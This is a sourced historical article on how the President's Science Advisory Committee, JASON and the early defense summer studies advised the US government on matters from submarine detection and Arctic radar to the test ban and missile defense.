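# JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee: part-time scientific advice to the US government

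## What were JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee?

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and JASON are two groups of leading scientists who have advised the United States government while keeping their university posts. PSAC was a White House committee of outside scientists that ran from 1957 to 1973. JASON, active since 1960, is a group of academic scientists who choose their own members and spend several weeks each summer on technical questions for the Pentagon and other agencies. Its name is not an acronym, and its members go by Jasons. The defense summer study came before both groups. It was a temporary group of scientists who worked together for weeks or months on one large military problem and then disbanded. Members of all these groups advised the government part-time, for days or weeks a year, and kept their main jobs elsewhere.

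### The wartime network

Much of the early advice concerned nuclear weapons, missiles, radar and submarines, and most of the people qualified to give it had gained their expertise at two wartime laboratories. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed microwave radar. Its founders chose the name to make outsiders think it studied nuclear physics, which then seemed too immature to affect the war. At its peak in 1945, it employed 3,500 people and spent close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later defense laboratory that hired many of its first employees from the Radiation Laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, and most of its staff returned to academia.

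*Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (Holbrow, 2006) describes a circle of physicists and engineers who thought highly of each other's abilities and were close friends with the officers they had worked beside. They had also learned that a new weapon is of little use until somebody can supply it, maintain it, train people on it and fit it into a strategy. Jerrold Zacharias, the MIT physicist who directed or helped direct five of the early summer studies, recruited from a small pool that Holbrow puts at about 200 people, including military leaders and industrial engineers as well as scientists.

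Washington's need for help from academic scientists grew with the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and Congress quadrupled the defense budget within two years. The armed services now had money for new weapons but lacked much of the scientific skill to judge them. The historian Alex Roland writes in his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986) that the services set up their own boards and committees in the late 1940s and shaped scientific advice to suit their separate purposes. An air force that had built its budget around long-range bombers was unlikely to hear from its own staff that the country relied on them too heavily. Professors with no career in the service had less to lose by saying so. But they had preferences too, and some of the physicists joined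 summer studies largely because they hoped to find alternatives to nuclear bombing.

Few of the wartime physicists wanted a government job. Panofsky (2006) recalled in *The Jasons* that most returned to academic work, and several consulted for government or industry in an unorganized way. Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and a Jason since 1965, adds that when the physicist John Wheeler and others tried to create a full-time organization for military research after 1957, they met with little enthusiasm. Herbert York was one exception. He directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and in 1958 became the first chief scientist of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's new research agency. But to recruit many of the best academic physicists, the government had to let them keep their university careers.

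### Summers, daily fees and secrets

The academic calendar made such terms possible. American universities commonly pay professors for a nine-month academic year, so in the summer they have no teaching, and no salary unless a research grant or outside work provides one. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, calls the group's early members "theorists with summers off". Theoretical physicists had no laboratory to supervise, so they could spend those months almost anywhere.

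Palladium's magazine history *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022) reports that many academic physicists more than doubled their salaries through summer consulting for the Defense Department in the years after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. If their university salaries covered the other nine months, the defense work paid over three times as much per month.

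Part-time advisers often work as consultants. They hold no permanent government post, and an agency or its contractor pays them for each day they work. JASON has always worked through a managing contractor, a nonprofit that holds its government contract and handles travel, security and finances. In 2004 a JASON member received $850 a day, or $25,500 for six five-day weeks. Finkbeiner notes that members could have made ten times more by consulting for industry, which suggests that by then pay was only a small part of why they attended.

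All of this work required access to secrets. A security clearance is an official determination that a person is eligible to see classified information, which the government restricts for reasons of national security. Both federal employees and contractors can hold one. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains that a clearance is not enough by itself, and that the holder should also have a demonstrated "need to know" the particular information. NIST's *need-to-know* glossary entry, which takes its definition from a presidential order, defines this as a determination within the executive branch that someone requires access to specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorized government function.

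A professor with a top-secret clearance but no assignment is not entitled to see any classified material. Working on a study gives the professor a need to know, so the agency that commissions the study has a large say in what its outside critics can learn.

Every participant in a summer study held a high clearance, so dozens of people could work on secret material and argue about it among themselves. PSAC's first chairman, the MIT president James Killian, had much wider access. President Eisenhower's letter of appointment granted him "full access to all plans, programs, and activities" involving science and technology, including those of the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (quoted in Bridger 2011, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*).

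Advisers with access to secret information could not discuss it openly. When President Truman decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, secrecy laws kept the scientists who knew most about such weapons from arguing against them in public, or even before Congress. The government could also end an adviser's usefulness by withdrawing their clearance, as it did in 1954 with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

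### Three forms of part-time advice

Each summer study had a sponsor, the agency that requested and paid for it. Between 1948 and 1957 the sponsors included the air force, the navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department. A university, most often MIT, usually hosted the study. The director recruited the participants, who typically worked together for 10 to 12 weeks, though not always in summer. Project East River, on civil defense, met in the winter of 1951–52. The group disbanded after delivering its report, so any further pressure to adopt its recommendations had to come from participants acting on their own.

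PSAC gave people from the same circle a permanent role advising the president. Its eighteen members served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month, according to Primack and von Hippel's *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, the appendix to their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*. The president's science adviser, a full-time aide with a staff of about a dozen scientists, chaired the committee. The members also supervised panels on specialized topics, which included several hundred more scientists. According to the Eisenhower Library's guide to the committee's records, *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), a small panel studied a question, usually after consulting experts from industry, universities and government, and brought a detailed report to the full committee, which sent the findings to the agencies concerned. About half of the panels'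 studies in the Eisenhower years dealt with national security.

PSAC ran no programs of its own. According to Primack and von Hippel, its main function was to give the president and the Budget Bureau independent advice that could check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of the executive agencies.

JASON's members meet for an unbroken stretch of work, as in a summer study, but the group continues from year to year, as PSAC did. In 2011 Finkbeiner counted 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. They give technical answers and do not advise on policy. JASON stands apart because its management alone decides whom to invite as members. The Defense Department chooses its other scientific advisers, who often come from the defense industry.

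| | Summer study | PSAC | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The study's director, largely from wartime colleagues | The president's science adviser, whom Eisenhower told to staff the committee | JASON's own management |
| Who asked the questions | Usually one sponsor, with whom the director might renegotiate the question | The president; the committee also set up panels on matters of interest to it | Five to ten agencies, which settle the wording with JASON |
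| How long the work lasted | Typically 10 to 12 weeks, once | Two days a month, over a four-year term | About six weeks each summer, for as long as a member stays |
| Who read the result | The sponsor, and others if the report got past it | The president, the Budget Bureau and the agencies | The sponsor, and sometimes Congress |
| Source | Holbrow | Bridger; Primack and von Hippel; Eisenhower Library | Finkbeiner |

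Each arrangement had a weakness. A summer study depended on the goodwill of its sponsor, which could suppress an unwelcome report, as the air force did with the report from Project Vista in 1951. PSAC depended mainly on the president, which gave it great influence under Eisenhower, who liked and trusted the scientists, but left it vulnerable under presidents who did not. JASON has worked for several agencies, so it might survive losing the support of one, although for its first four decades a single Pentagon agency controlled the channel through which the others paid.

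JASON's sponsors also have considerable control over who reads its work. Half to three-quarters of its studies were classified when Finkbeiner wrote, and even unclassified texts may be restricted. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is a short unclassified summary of a study, required by Congress, of how the plutonium cores of American nuclear weapons change with age. A notice on its cover limits distribution to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the warheads, and its contractors. The agency tried to keep the summary from the public, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), and the full text came out only in August 2026. The Union disputes the agency's case for making new cores and had an interest in the summary's release, but the cover notice itself shows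 that distribution was restricted.

### From 1948 to 2026

The first summer study, Project Lexington, met in 1948, and nine more major ones followed by 1957. The American Institute of Physics' *United States. Science Advisory Committee* records that Truman established a science committee within the Office of Defense Mobilization on April 20, 1951. It sat several layers of bureaucracy below the president, who seldom consulted it. Sputnik went into orbit on October 4, 1957, and on November 29 Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and enlarged it as PSAC. JASON began in January 1960 with around 20 physicists. ARPA funded it, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) was its first managing contractor. President Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973. That year JASON moved from IDA to the Stanford Research Institute, and later to the MITRE Corporation. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA,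 broke with JASON in the early 2000s, and a more senior Pentagon office took over the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end its support. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* reports that Congress responded by directing the Pentagon to engage the group "on an ongoing basis". For fiscal year 2021, the House added $3 million for overhead costs after the Pentagon had requested nothing. The summary of the plutonium study, dated March 25, 2026, has MITRE's address on its cover.

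## How did a defense summer study work, and what did the first ones produce?

Jerrold Zacharias did the most to shape the method of the summer study. He was deputy director of the first one, in 1948, and based his rules partly on what he thought had gone wrong with it. He set them out in a 1961 talk at Harvard. *The Summer Study* (Marvin and Weyl, 1966) is a guide for organizers built around that talk. Marvin and Weyl both worked in the navy's research establishment, and the navy had run 18 such studies by then.

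### From a question to a report

A study began when a military service or another agency brought a problem to a university, and the study leader's first task was to renegotiate that problem. Marvin and Weyl recommend a few questions that the group must answer within a much wider area that it may explore. A group with too narrow a question could not compare the sponsor's favored weapon with the alternatives. Marvin and Weyl write that whenever later reviewers found that a study needed correcting, the reason was that its question had been too narrow.

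The leader then recruited members, as Zacharias did from his pool of about 200. Marvin and Weyl thought a study worked best with 30 to 50 members, led by a steering group of at least five people who did not all think alike. They preferred members who could take up an unfamiliar problem, since the group could call in specialists to testify. Members represented only themselves, not an employer or a discipline.

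Officers and engineers briefed the whole group on secret plans and equipment. Members of the 1952 air defense study also went to Canada to see a demonstration of an inexpensive radar device from McGill University. After the briefings, Zacharias divided the members into working groups and mostly left them alone to reshape the problem. They were his equals, and the MIT physicist Albert Hill recalled that if Zacharias had kept writing instructions on the board, "we would have thrown him out" (quoted by Holbrow).

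Marvin and Weyl estimated that a study group produced little in its first month, while members got to know the problem and each other. A study much shorter than two months was at a severe disadvantage, and busy people could rarely arrange to spend five months on one. Studies usually lasted 10 to 12 weeks. At the members' regular rates of pay, a study cost $100,000 to $150,000 a month.

The final report worked best as a short list of firm recommendations with the technical detail in appendices. Marvin and Weyl warn that members tended to start worrying about its form in the first or second week, before they had anything to put in it. The steering group then presented the results to the sponsor's senior officials and defended them before a series of reviewing committees. Even if the sponsor did nothing, some participants went home and started their own research on what they had learned.

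### Lexington and Hartwell

Zacharias insisted on a broad question because of Project Lexington. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission and the air force asked a group of about twenty scientists whether a nuclear reactor could power an aircraft, and the group said it could. Holbrow says the director, MIT chemical engineer Walter Whitman, restricted members to technical feasibility, so they could not ask whether such an aircraft was worth building or whether some other technology might keep a plane aloft as long. The group wrote in its report that "crashes may occur, and the site of the crash will be uninhabitable", but gave no other reason why the aircraft might be impractical. The air force continued its development program until 1961 and never put a nuclear aircraft into service.

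Marvin and Weyl judge Lexington more favorably. They think its findings held up well, and they say its purpose included assessing the military gains from nuclear flight. But they concede that the group made no comparable forecast for the competing chemically fueled aircraft and rockets. Such a forecast might have ended the program sooner, though the air force could have ignored that too.

In 1950 the navy asked Zacharias to lead Project Hartwell, a study of defenses against submarines. The Soviet submarine fleet was growing, and the new NATO alliance depended on American supplies crossing the Atlantic. Zacharias persuaded the chief of naval operations, the navy's senior officer, to change the subject to the security of overseas transport. Sinking submarines would help protect the supplies, but so would ships too fast for submarines to catch and ports that could unload ships quickly. Hartwell's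 33 full-time members worked from early July to the end of August. The first volume of their *Report on Security of Overseas Transport* (1950) has 266 pages.

The group's best-known proposal relied on the recently discovered deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean where temperature and pressure combine to trap sound. Low-frequency noise can travel very long distances through it. The Hartwell scientists proposed an extensive network of listening devices on the sea floor to detect and track submarines from far away. The navy built the network and named it SOSUS, for sound surveillance system.

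| What Hartwell proposed | What the navy did |
|---|---|
| A listening network on the sea floor | Built SOSUS |
| A fleet of fast merchant ships | Backed the new Mariner class of cargo ships |
| New antisubmarine weapons and tactics, including nuclear depth charges, helicopters and radar for finding snorkels | Used the report as a guide for years of development, and some of the systems entered service |
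| More research on oceanography and underwater sound | Expanded its program, which later studies also urged |
| Faster loading and unloading in port | Did not follow through to the same degree |
| Dispersed port facilities and stronger harbor defenses | Did not follow through to the same degree |

Marvin and Weyl report the gaps in the last two rows, some of which remained in 1966, whereas Holbrow writes that the navy adopted all of Hartwell's recommendations. Marvin and Weyl's version is more credible because Weyl's own office had coordinated the study and had every reason to claim a complete success. The neglected proposals all came from the part of the question that Zacharias had added. That wider scope still helped bring about the Mariner ships, although Marvin and Weyl credit the study with "the added margin of persuasion" and not with the original idea.

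The State Department tried the method the same year on a problem that was only partly technical. Project Troy brought in physicists and social scientists to work out how to get broadcasts past Soviet jamming, what the broadcasts should contain, and how to learn more about Soviet societies. Holbrow lists MIT's Center for International Studies among the project's results.

### Charles and Lincoln Laboratory

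After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the air force needed outside help to improve its air defenses. Its radar stations reported aircraft by telephone and teletype, and operators plotted them on plexiglass with grease pencils. A large raid would have overwhelmed this system. The air force asked MIT to set up an air defense laboratory, but Killian, then MIT's president, insisted that a study group first confirm the need for one and choose its projects. The group, Project Charles, met in 1951 under Wheeler Loomis of the University of Illinois, with Zacharias as associate director. It found that the technology for a much better defense existed, and MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory, largely with air force money.

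The laboratory's main project became SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Radars would send their data directly to a computer, which would track every aircraft and help controllers guide fighters to the intruders. No existing computer was fast or reliable enough, so the air force paid for further work on Whirlwind, an experimental vacuum-tube computer at MIT. Whirlwind's engineers developed magnetic core memory during that work.

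Before Project Charles, an air force committee under the MIT physicist George Valley had recommended the laboratory, and the navy had funded the Whirlwind computer since the 1940s. The study's contribution was to convince MIT and all three services that the plan was sound enough to commit to.

### The Arctic radar line

The air force was happy to pay for research but opposed building an extensive defense network. Several physicists wanted one, beginning with a chain of radar stations across the Arctic. Bombers flying over the pole would cross the chain hours before they reached American cities. Air force planners had proposed something similar in 1946 but dropped it to save money, and Project Charles revived the idea.

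Radio communication in the Arctic had been too unreliable for such a chain. Scientists had recently found that they could send signals long distances by reflecting them off the E layer, part of the electrically charged upper atmosphere, and the physicists believed this solved the problem. Staffing the stations was harder because aircraft would be the only way to reach them for much of the year, which made every extra person expensive. A Lincoln Laboratory member joked that military bases needed "cooks for the drivers and drivers for the cooks". The scientists proposed automatic devices that would let one man run the radar and the radio and still have time to cook and sleep.

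Project East River, the civil defense study of 1951–52, gave them another argument by concluding that civil defense would be useful only with several hours' warning of an attack, which only Arctic radar could provide. Its participants included I. I. Rabi, a physicist who had mentored Zacharias, and Lloyd Berkner, a radio physicist whose organization administered the study. Zacharias then arranged another study at Lincoln Laboratory for the summer of 1952, with about twenty full-time members and as many part-time consultants. It recommended starting at once on what became the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, which it estimated would cost $370 million to build and $106 million a year to run.

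The organizers of the 1952 summer study had favored the line before the study began. Holbrow describes "a concerted effort to build a strong case" for the line, so the study was closer to advocacy than Hartwell had been. The air force had grounds to suspect that the group had chosen its conclusion in advance, though this does not mean the engineering was wrong.

The scientists went directly to civilian officials instead of leaving the air force to decide what happened to their report. In May 1952 the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop had already told the public that a useful air defense was possible and that the air force opposed it. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, sat in on many of the group's meetings. In September Berkner and the director of East River briefed the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, a civilian agency that advised the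 president on mobilization. Six days later the chairman took the case to President Truman and the National Security Council. Holbrow writes that the report reached the council before the group sent it to the air force.

Truman asked the Pentagon for an estimate. An air force panel advised him to wait for more research, and the military chiefs agreed. Truman still signed a directive on December 31, 1952, ordering the first stations. Zacharias said much later that air defense was sold to Truman "over the dead body of the air force".

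But the new administration was slow to commit. After Eisenhower took office, the Alsops published three columns on the secret Lincoln findings and put the cost of a full system, with fighters and missiles as well as radar, at $16 billion to $20 billion. TIME's *Maginot Line of the Air* reported that Eisenhower said he had never studied the Lincoln report in detail, and that other officials said no air defense study was under active consideration. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. That October the National Security Council approved most of the Lincoln group's program. Twenty-five men died building the DEW Line, which began full operation in July 1957 with 58 stations along 3,000 miles of the Arctic.

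### The air force's case

The air force had serious reasons for resisting. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, told the public in February 1951 that about 70 percent of attacking bombers would get through even with many more fighters, guns and radars. He received estimates that the existing defenses would shoot down only around ten percent. Against atomic bombs, a defense that stopped a third of the attackers would still leave many cities in ruins. Vandenberg believed the Soviet Union held back because it feared heavier retaliation from the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American long-range bomber force. He also thought the best way to stop Soviet bombs was to destroy them and their bombers at their bases. Arctic radar would therefore take money from the force he believed was preventing war.

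Others besides the enthusiasts for bombing objected too. Much of the proposed equipment had never operated through an Arctic winter. RAND, a research organization that advised the air force, recommended in late 1952 that the country first close nearer gaps, such as the lack of radar coverage at low altitude. General Benjamin Chidlaw, who ran the air force's Air Defense Command and stood to gain from a larger program, also warned against a rush. One officer told TIME, "There isn't any line you can hold in the air." That officer and others feared that the public would trust the proposed line as France had trusted the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that failed to stop the German invasion of 1940.

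The Lincoln group replied that France's mistake was to depend on a single system, and that a country relying on retaliation alone was repeating it. Early warning would also protect SAC, whose bombers were easy targets on the ground. Vandenberg came to accept this last point, and it became one of the main military reasons for the line.

Later events gave each side some support. In a July 1953 exercise, SAC sent 94 bombers against the country's defenses at night, and the defenders intercepted seven. The result supported both the scientists' complaint about the existing system and the air force's belief that most bombers would get through. The DEW Line's radars were designed to find aircraft, but three months after the line opened, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. According to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, the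 Defense Department felt increasingly burdened by what it had agreed to spend on air defense. The line provided warning of bombers, as its designers had promised, but the air force was right that the threat could change faster than a fixed defense.

### Vista, ZORC and the Oppenheimer hearing

Project Vista, at the California Institute of Technology in 1951, had gone much worse for the scientists. It studied how to defend Western Europe against larger Soviet forces, and it recommended small nuclear weapons for the army to use on the battlefield. This angered Vista's air force sponsors, because uranium and plutonium were scarce and every such weapon would leave less for SAC's bombs. They were angrier still when they learned that Oppenheimer had advised the group on these weapons, since he had also opposed the hydrogen bomb.

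The air force refused to accept Vista's report. The copies that escaped destruction went to the Pentagon and disappeared, and secrecy kept the participants quiet. The Arctic radar line had been taken up by civilian officials and helped by public demand for protection from atomic attack, but Vista had no comparable support. Even so, the army later acquired tactical nuclear weapons, which Holbrow counts among Vista's results.

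The scientists' success with the DEW Line brought retaliation. In May 1953 *Fortune* magazine published an unsigned article, written with information from air force leaders, about a group it called ZORC. The letters stood for Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology. The article accused them and Berkner of hijacking the 1952 study to weaken SAC. The four men had worked together to make the country less dependent on massive bombing, but there is no good evidence for the belief of some air force officials that they tried to abolish SAC.

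The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a four-week closed hearing in April and May 1954, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. The case against him also included his past left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. But the questioners pressed all four members of the supposed group about their work on Vista and the Lincoln study. Holbrow believes that resentment of the scientists' influence on policy played a significant role.

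Testimony in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edited transcript, shows how a dispute over strategy entered a security hearing. David Griggs, a former air force chief scientist, explained what the letters ZORC stood for and said that a member of the group had applied them to the four men. General Roscoe Wilson told the board that Soviet leaders could not risk losing their home base, and that only air power could attack it. He was also troubled by a pattern in Oppenheimer's actions that he dated from Vista. Wilson may have been right about air power, but Oppenheimer's disagreement with him was not evidence that Oppenheimer would betray secrets.

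The summer studies continued after the hearing ended Oppenheimer's government work. In October 1954, less than six months later, Zacharias opened Project Lamplight, a study of the navy's part in air defense. With 87 full-time participants, it was one of the largest yet.

### What a summer study needed

The navy had a reason to sponsor Lamplight. The government had canceled its large aircraft carrier program in 1949, which shut it out of strategic bombing, and it was looking for a new role. Hartwell gave it one, protecting the Atlantic. Project Nobska, in the summer of 1956, gave it a larger one when participants realized that submarines could carry solid-fueled missiles with nuclear warheads. That idea became the Polaris system, which Marvin and Weyl consider the outstanding achievement of any summer study. The air force, by contrast, already had the leading role and the most to lose from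 a change in strategy.

Even the navy acted on only part of the advice it received. It ignored Nobska's warnings about low-frequency sonar for another two years. In 1962, reviewers of a 1957 study of sea mines found that its main conclusions were still valid and that little progress had been made. In November 1959 the chief of naval operations complained that the navy was overlooking many recommendations from such reports, and asked for a list of what had happened to each one.

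A sense of crisis, and the money that came with it, mattered as much as the sponsor's attitude. The Arctic radar line is the clearest example, because the basic idea changed much less than the response to it. It was abandoned in 1946 for lack of funds, when only the United States had atomic bombs. In 1952, with a war in Korea and a much larger defense budget, the president issued a directive in its favor despite military advice against it. The full program went ahead only after the Soviet thermonuclear test, when, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, there was a general feeling in government that "money was no object".

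Berkner's route to the White House had worked once, but the people involved suffered badly for it. A study could avoid the problem if the president sponsored it himself. Eisenhower did this with the Technological Capabilities Panel of 1954–55, which assessed the danger of a Soviet surprise attack and reported to him.

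## How did the President's Science Advisory Committee gain and lose its influence?

The committee that became PSAC had little to do in its first years. According to a document in the Ford Library, the idea of a presidential science adviser first came up in 1950 and failed because some scientists and the Pentagon's Research and Development Board opposed it. Truman settled instead for the 1951 committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization, the agency that managed war production for Korea. Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, writes that Truman never asked for the committee's advice and that its members nearly resigned together. With Truman's term ending, they decided to wait to see whether Eisenhower would make better use of them.

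Eisenhower's main early use of scientists from this circle was the Technological Capabilities Panel of 1954–55, under Killian and Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid. Holbrow lists among the panel's results signals intelligence (the interception of an adversary's transmissions) and reconnaissance by satellites and high-altitude aircraft. The aircraft was the U-2, which photographed Soviet bases from above the reach of fighters. The first satellite system, Corona, followed in 1960 and returned its exposed film to Earth in capsules. It flew 145 missions, according to Richard Garwin's *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* (2022). Garwin, a physicist at IBM, served on PSAC and several of its panels.

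The panel's success did little to raise the committee's standing. Early in 1957 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, cut support for basic research by 10 percent, and the air force and navy prepared to cancel 600 research projects. Rabi, then the committee's chairman, complained to Eisenhower, who sympathized but did nothing.

### Into the White House

Sputnik changed this within days. Eisenhower knew that the satellite mattered mainly for what it implied about Soviet missiles, but the public was alarmed. On October 15, 1957, he met the committee and asked whether the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of American science. Rabi answered that the United States still had some advantages but that the Soviets could quickly overtake it unless it acted vigorously. He said many policy questions reaching the president had a strong scientific component and urged him to appoint a science adviser.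 Killian added that the adviser would need a committee to support him, and Eisenhower agreed to both proposals.

Eisenhower announced Killian's appointment on November 7, and the committee's move to the White House took effect on December 1. Rabi's friendship with the president had helped. They had met at Columbia University, where Eisenhower, then its president, greeted Rabi as one of its employees. Rabi told him that the professors were not employees of the university but the university itself, and Eisenhower liked him for it.

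Eisenhower also had political reasons to listen. Each armed service wanted its own missile program and had frightening estimates of Soviet strength to support its case. The historian Charles Maier, whom Rigden quotes, thought the scientists appealed to Eisenhower because they seemed less tied to particular interests and reassured the public. Shortly before his death, Eisenhower told Killian that the scientists "seemed to be there to help the country and not to help themselves".

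### How advice reached the president

The arrangement worked because its full-time and part-time members did different jobs. The science adviser was in the White House every day, knew which decisions were coming and could see the president about them. At their monthly meetings, the part-time members judged the specialist panels' findings. The same small staff served both the adviser and the committee, according to the Eisenhower Library. Killian was the first adviser, followed in July 1959 by George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, and under Kennedy by Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT.

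Panel members could follow one subject for years. The Strategic Military Panel, whose long-time members included Garwin, Panofsky and the physicists Hans Bethe and Sidney Drell, kept track of missile defenses and US nuclear forces. Garwin's Military Aircraft Panel met for two days every month and made field trips to see how the air force, navy and marines worked. He could do this because his contract with IBM let him spend a third of his time advising the government.

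Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, note that a decision maker usually has plenty of technical information from his own staff. But that staff often worked for the agency that wanted the program. PSAC could tell the president whether people with no stake in a weapon believed what its sponsors said about it.

This gave the committee influence over decisions the president made himself, but much less over those he left to the services. In the 1960s Garwin's panel argued for what became GPS, a satellite navigation system that would let aircraft bomb accurately by knowing their own position. Garwin presented it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Admiral Thomas Moorer told him that he did not have $50 million to spare that year and would spend it on a ship if he did.

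### Missile defense and the test ban

Missile defense was one of PSAC's first questions. In November 1957 the army proposed turning its antiaircraft missile into an antiballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming warheads. It said the work would take no more than three years and cost $6.7 billion. The air force disputed the army's claims and then announced its own system. Primack and von Hippel (1974) report that Eisenhower consulted PSAC and refused to deploy the army's system because the technology was inadequate. On the committee's advice he also created a civilian post in the Pentagon, the director of defense research and engineering, to supervise the services' research. Herbert York, a PSAC member, was the first director. Kennedy attacked the refusal in his 1960 campaign, but after the election his own science advisers persuaded him that Eisenhower had been right.

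The committee's advice on a nuclear test ban shows how useful a second opinion was. In 1955 Eisenhower asked why the country needed more bombs, and met with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. All three opposed a ban, and Teller said that ending tests would be "a crime against humanity". At the time, Eisenhower had no scientists of his own to tell him whether others in the field agreed.

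By early 1958 he did, and Killian set up a panel under Bethe to determine whether the United States could detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere, how the two countries' nuclear forces compared, and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. The panel's report went to the National Security Council in March. PSAC then reviewed it for the president and, with one member dissenting, recommended an end to testing in principle and talks with the Soviet Union about monitoring. Killian, Rabi and Bethe also told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones, so a ban would preserve the lead.

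That last argument depended on a judgment about strategy as well as on physics, and Teller and Lawrence were as well qualified in physics as the men who made the argument. PSAC had mainly shown the president that there was a technical dispute, rather than settling it. Eisenhower made a test ban one of his main goals, but after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960 he ran out of time to negotiate it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ban under Kennedy.

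Eisenhower did not always defer to scientists. The Gaither Report, which Rigden attributes to the committee in its last weeks at the Office of Defense Mobilization, warned in November 1957 that the Soviet Union could devastate the United States and urged fallout shelters on an enormous scale. Eisenhower knew that the underlying intelligence was flawed and discounted the report.

### Losing ground under Johnson

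Rigden dates PSAC's decline from the end of Kennedy's presidency. Its influence fell partly because the Pentagon depended less on outsiders. During the 1960s the services hired their own experts and, as Holbrow describes, learned to plan large projects themselves using systems analysis, the formal comparison of whole weapons systems by cost and effect. The Pentagon's research director, whose post PSAC had recommended, became a rival source of advice. When the committee later opposed missile defense, the director, John Foster, was one of the system's chief defenders.

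The committee also took in social scientists, medical researchers and people from industry. David Beckler, its former staff director, thought this turned an unusually effective team into a set of specialists who each gave advice on their own subject (quoted by Rigden). But the president's problems had changed too. The Nixon Library's *FG 209 President's Science Advisory Committee*, a guide to the White House files on the committee, lists hunger, cancer, housing and medical care among the committee's later topics, and a group of wartime physicists would have had little to offer on those.

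The Vietnam War further distanced the scientists from Johnson. Many prominent scientists had private doubts about the war. In 1966 some of them wrote a secret study for JASON that found the bombing of North Vietnam ineffective, but Johnson kept bombing. The war also weakened him politically, making it harder for him to resist pressure for a missile defense.

Johnson at first resisted building a missile defense. When the Joint Chiefs recommended one against China in late 1965, a year after China's first nuclear test, he sided with his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who opposed it. The PSAC scientists had argued for years that an attacker could overwhelm any such defense with multiple warheads, or confuse it with decoys and other penetration aids. But the Soviet Union had begun to build a system around Moscow, and in 1967 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued on television for an American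 one.

McNamara made a last attempt to stop deployment of a missile defense by bringing every past and present presidential science adviser and director of defense research to meet Johnson. All of them except Foster told Johnson why they opposed deployment, but he was not impressed. On September 14, 1967, Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make the lack of a missile defense an issue in the 1968 campaign. Four days later, McNamara announced a "light" system against Chinese missiles.

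In the same speech, McNamara named the scientists as opponents of a heavy defense against the Soviet Union. He did not mention that all of them except Foster had also opposed the light system he was announcing. Primack and von Hippel, two physicists who favored more public advice, call this half the truth. Johnson was entitled to overrule his advisers for political reasons, but McNamara made it sound as if Johnson had followed their advice.

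### The missile defense hearings

Some of the advisers took the argument outside the government. In March 1968, Bethe and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* explaining why a missile defense of American cities would fail. The article grew out of a talk they had given the previous December, and Bethe had spent the ten days before the talk phoning Pentagon officials to ask them to clear the text. In March 1969, Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified against the system before a Senate subcommittee. Three of the four had held the top science posts under Eisenhower, so senators could no longer assume that the experts supported the Pentagon.

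Nixon, now president, announced his own version, called Safeguard, on March 14, 1969. It used much the same equipment but moved the missiles away from cities, where residents had objected to them. Its main purpose was to protect American missile bases. The Pentagon said it had consulted outside scientists, and the subcommittee asked which ones.

David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, named Panofsky as an adviser on the Safeguard decision. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he had not advised on it. He had met Packard by chance at an airport and talked with him for about half an hour, and he thought Safeguard unwise. Further questions revealed that the administration had consulted PSAC three days after Nixon announced the system. Almost all the members opposed it, and the administration asked them to keep their views confidential, but it offered the Senate one member as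 a witness, Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to support a limited deployment. The Senate approved the first two sites in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie.

A similar thing happened in 1970, when Foster told the subcommittee that he had asked a group of scientists, more of them opponents of Safeguard than supporters, to set politics aside and say whether it would work. He said their report had found that the equipment "will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two of the group, Drell and the physicist Marvin Goldberger, had each chaired PSAC's Strategic Military Panel. Both wrote to the subcommittee that the report had taken no such position, and Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any angle. The Pentagon then released the report. The group believed that a cheaper way to defend the missile bases was possible,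 and it had not agreed about defending the population against China.

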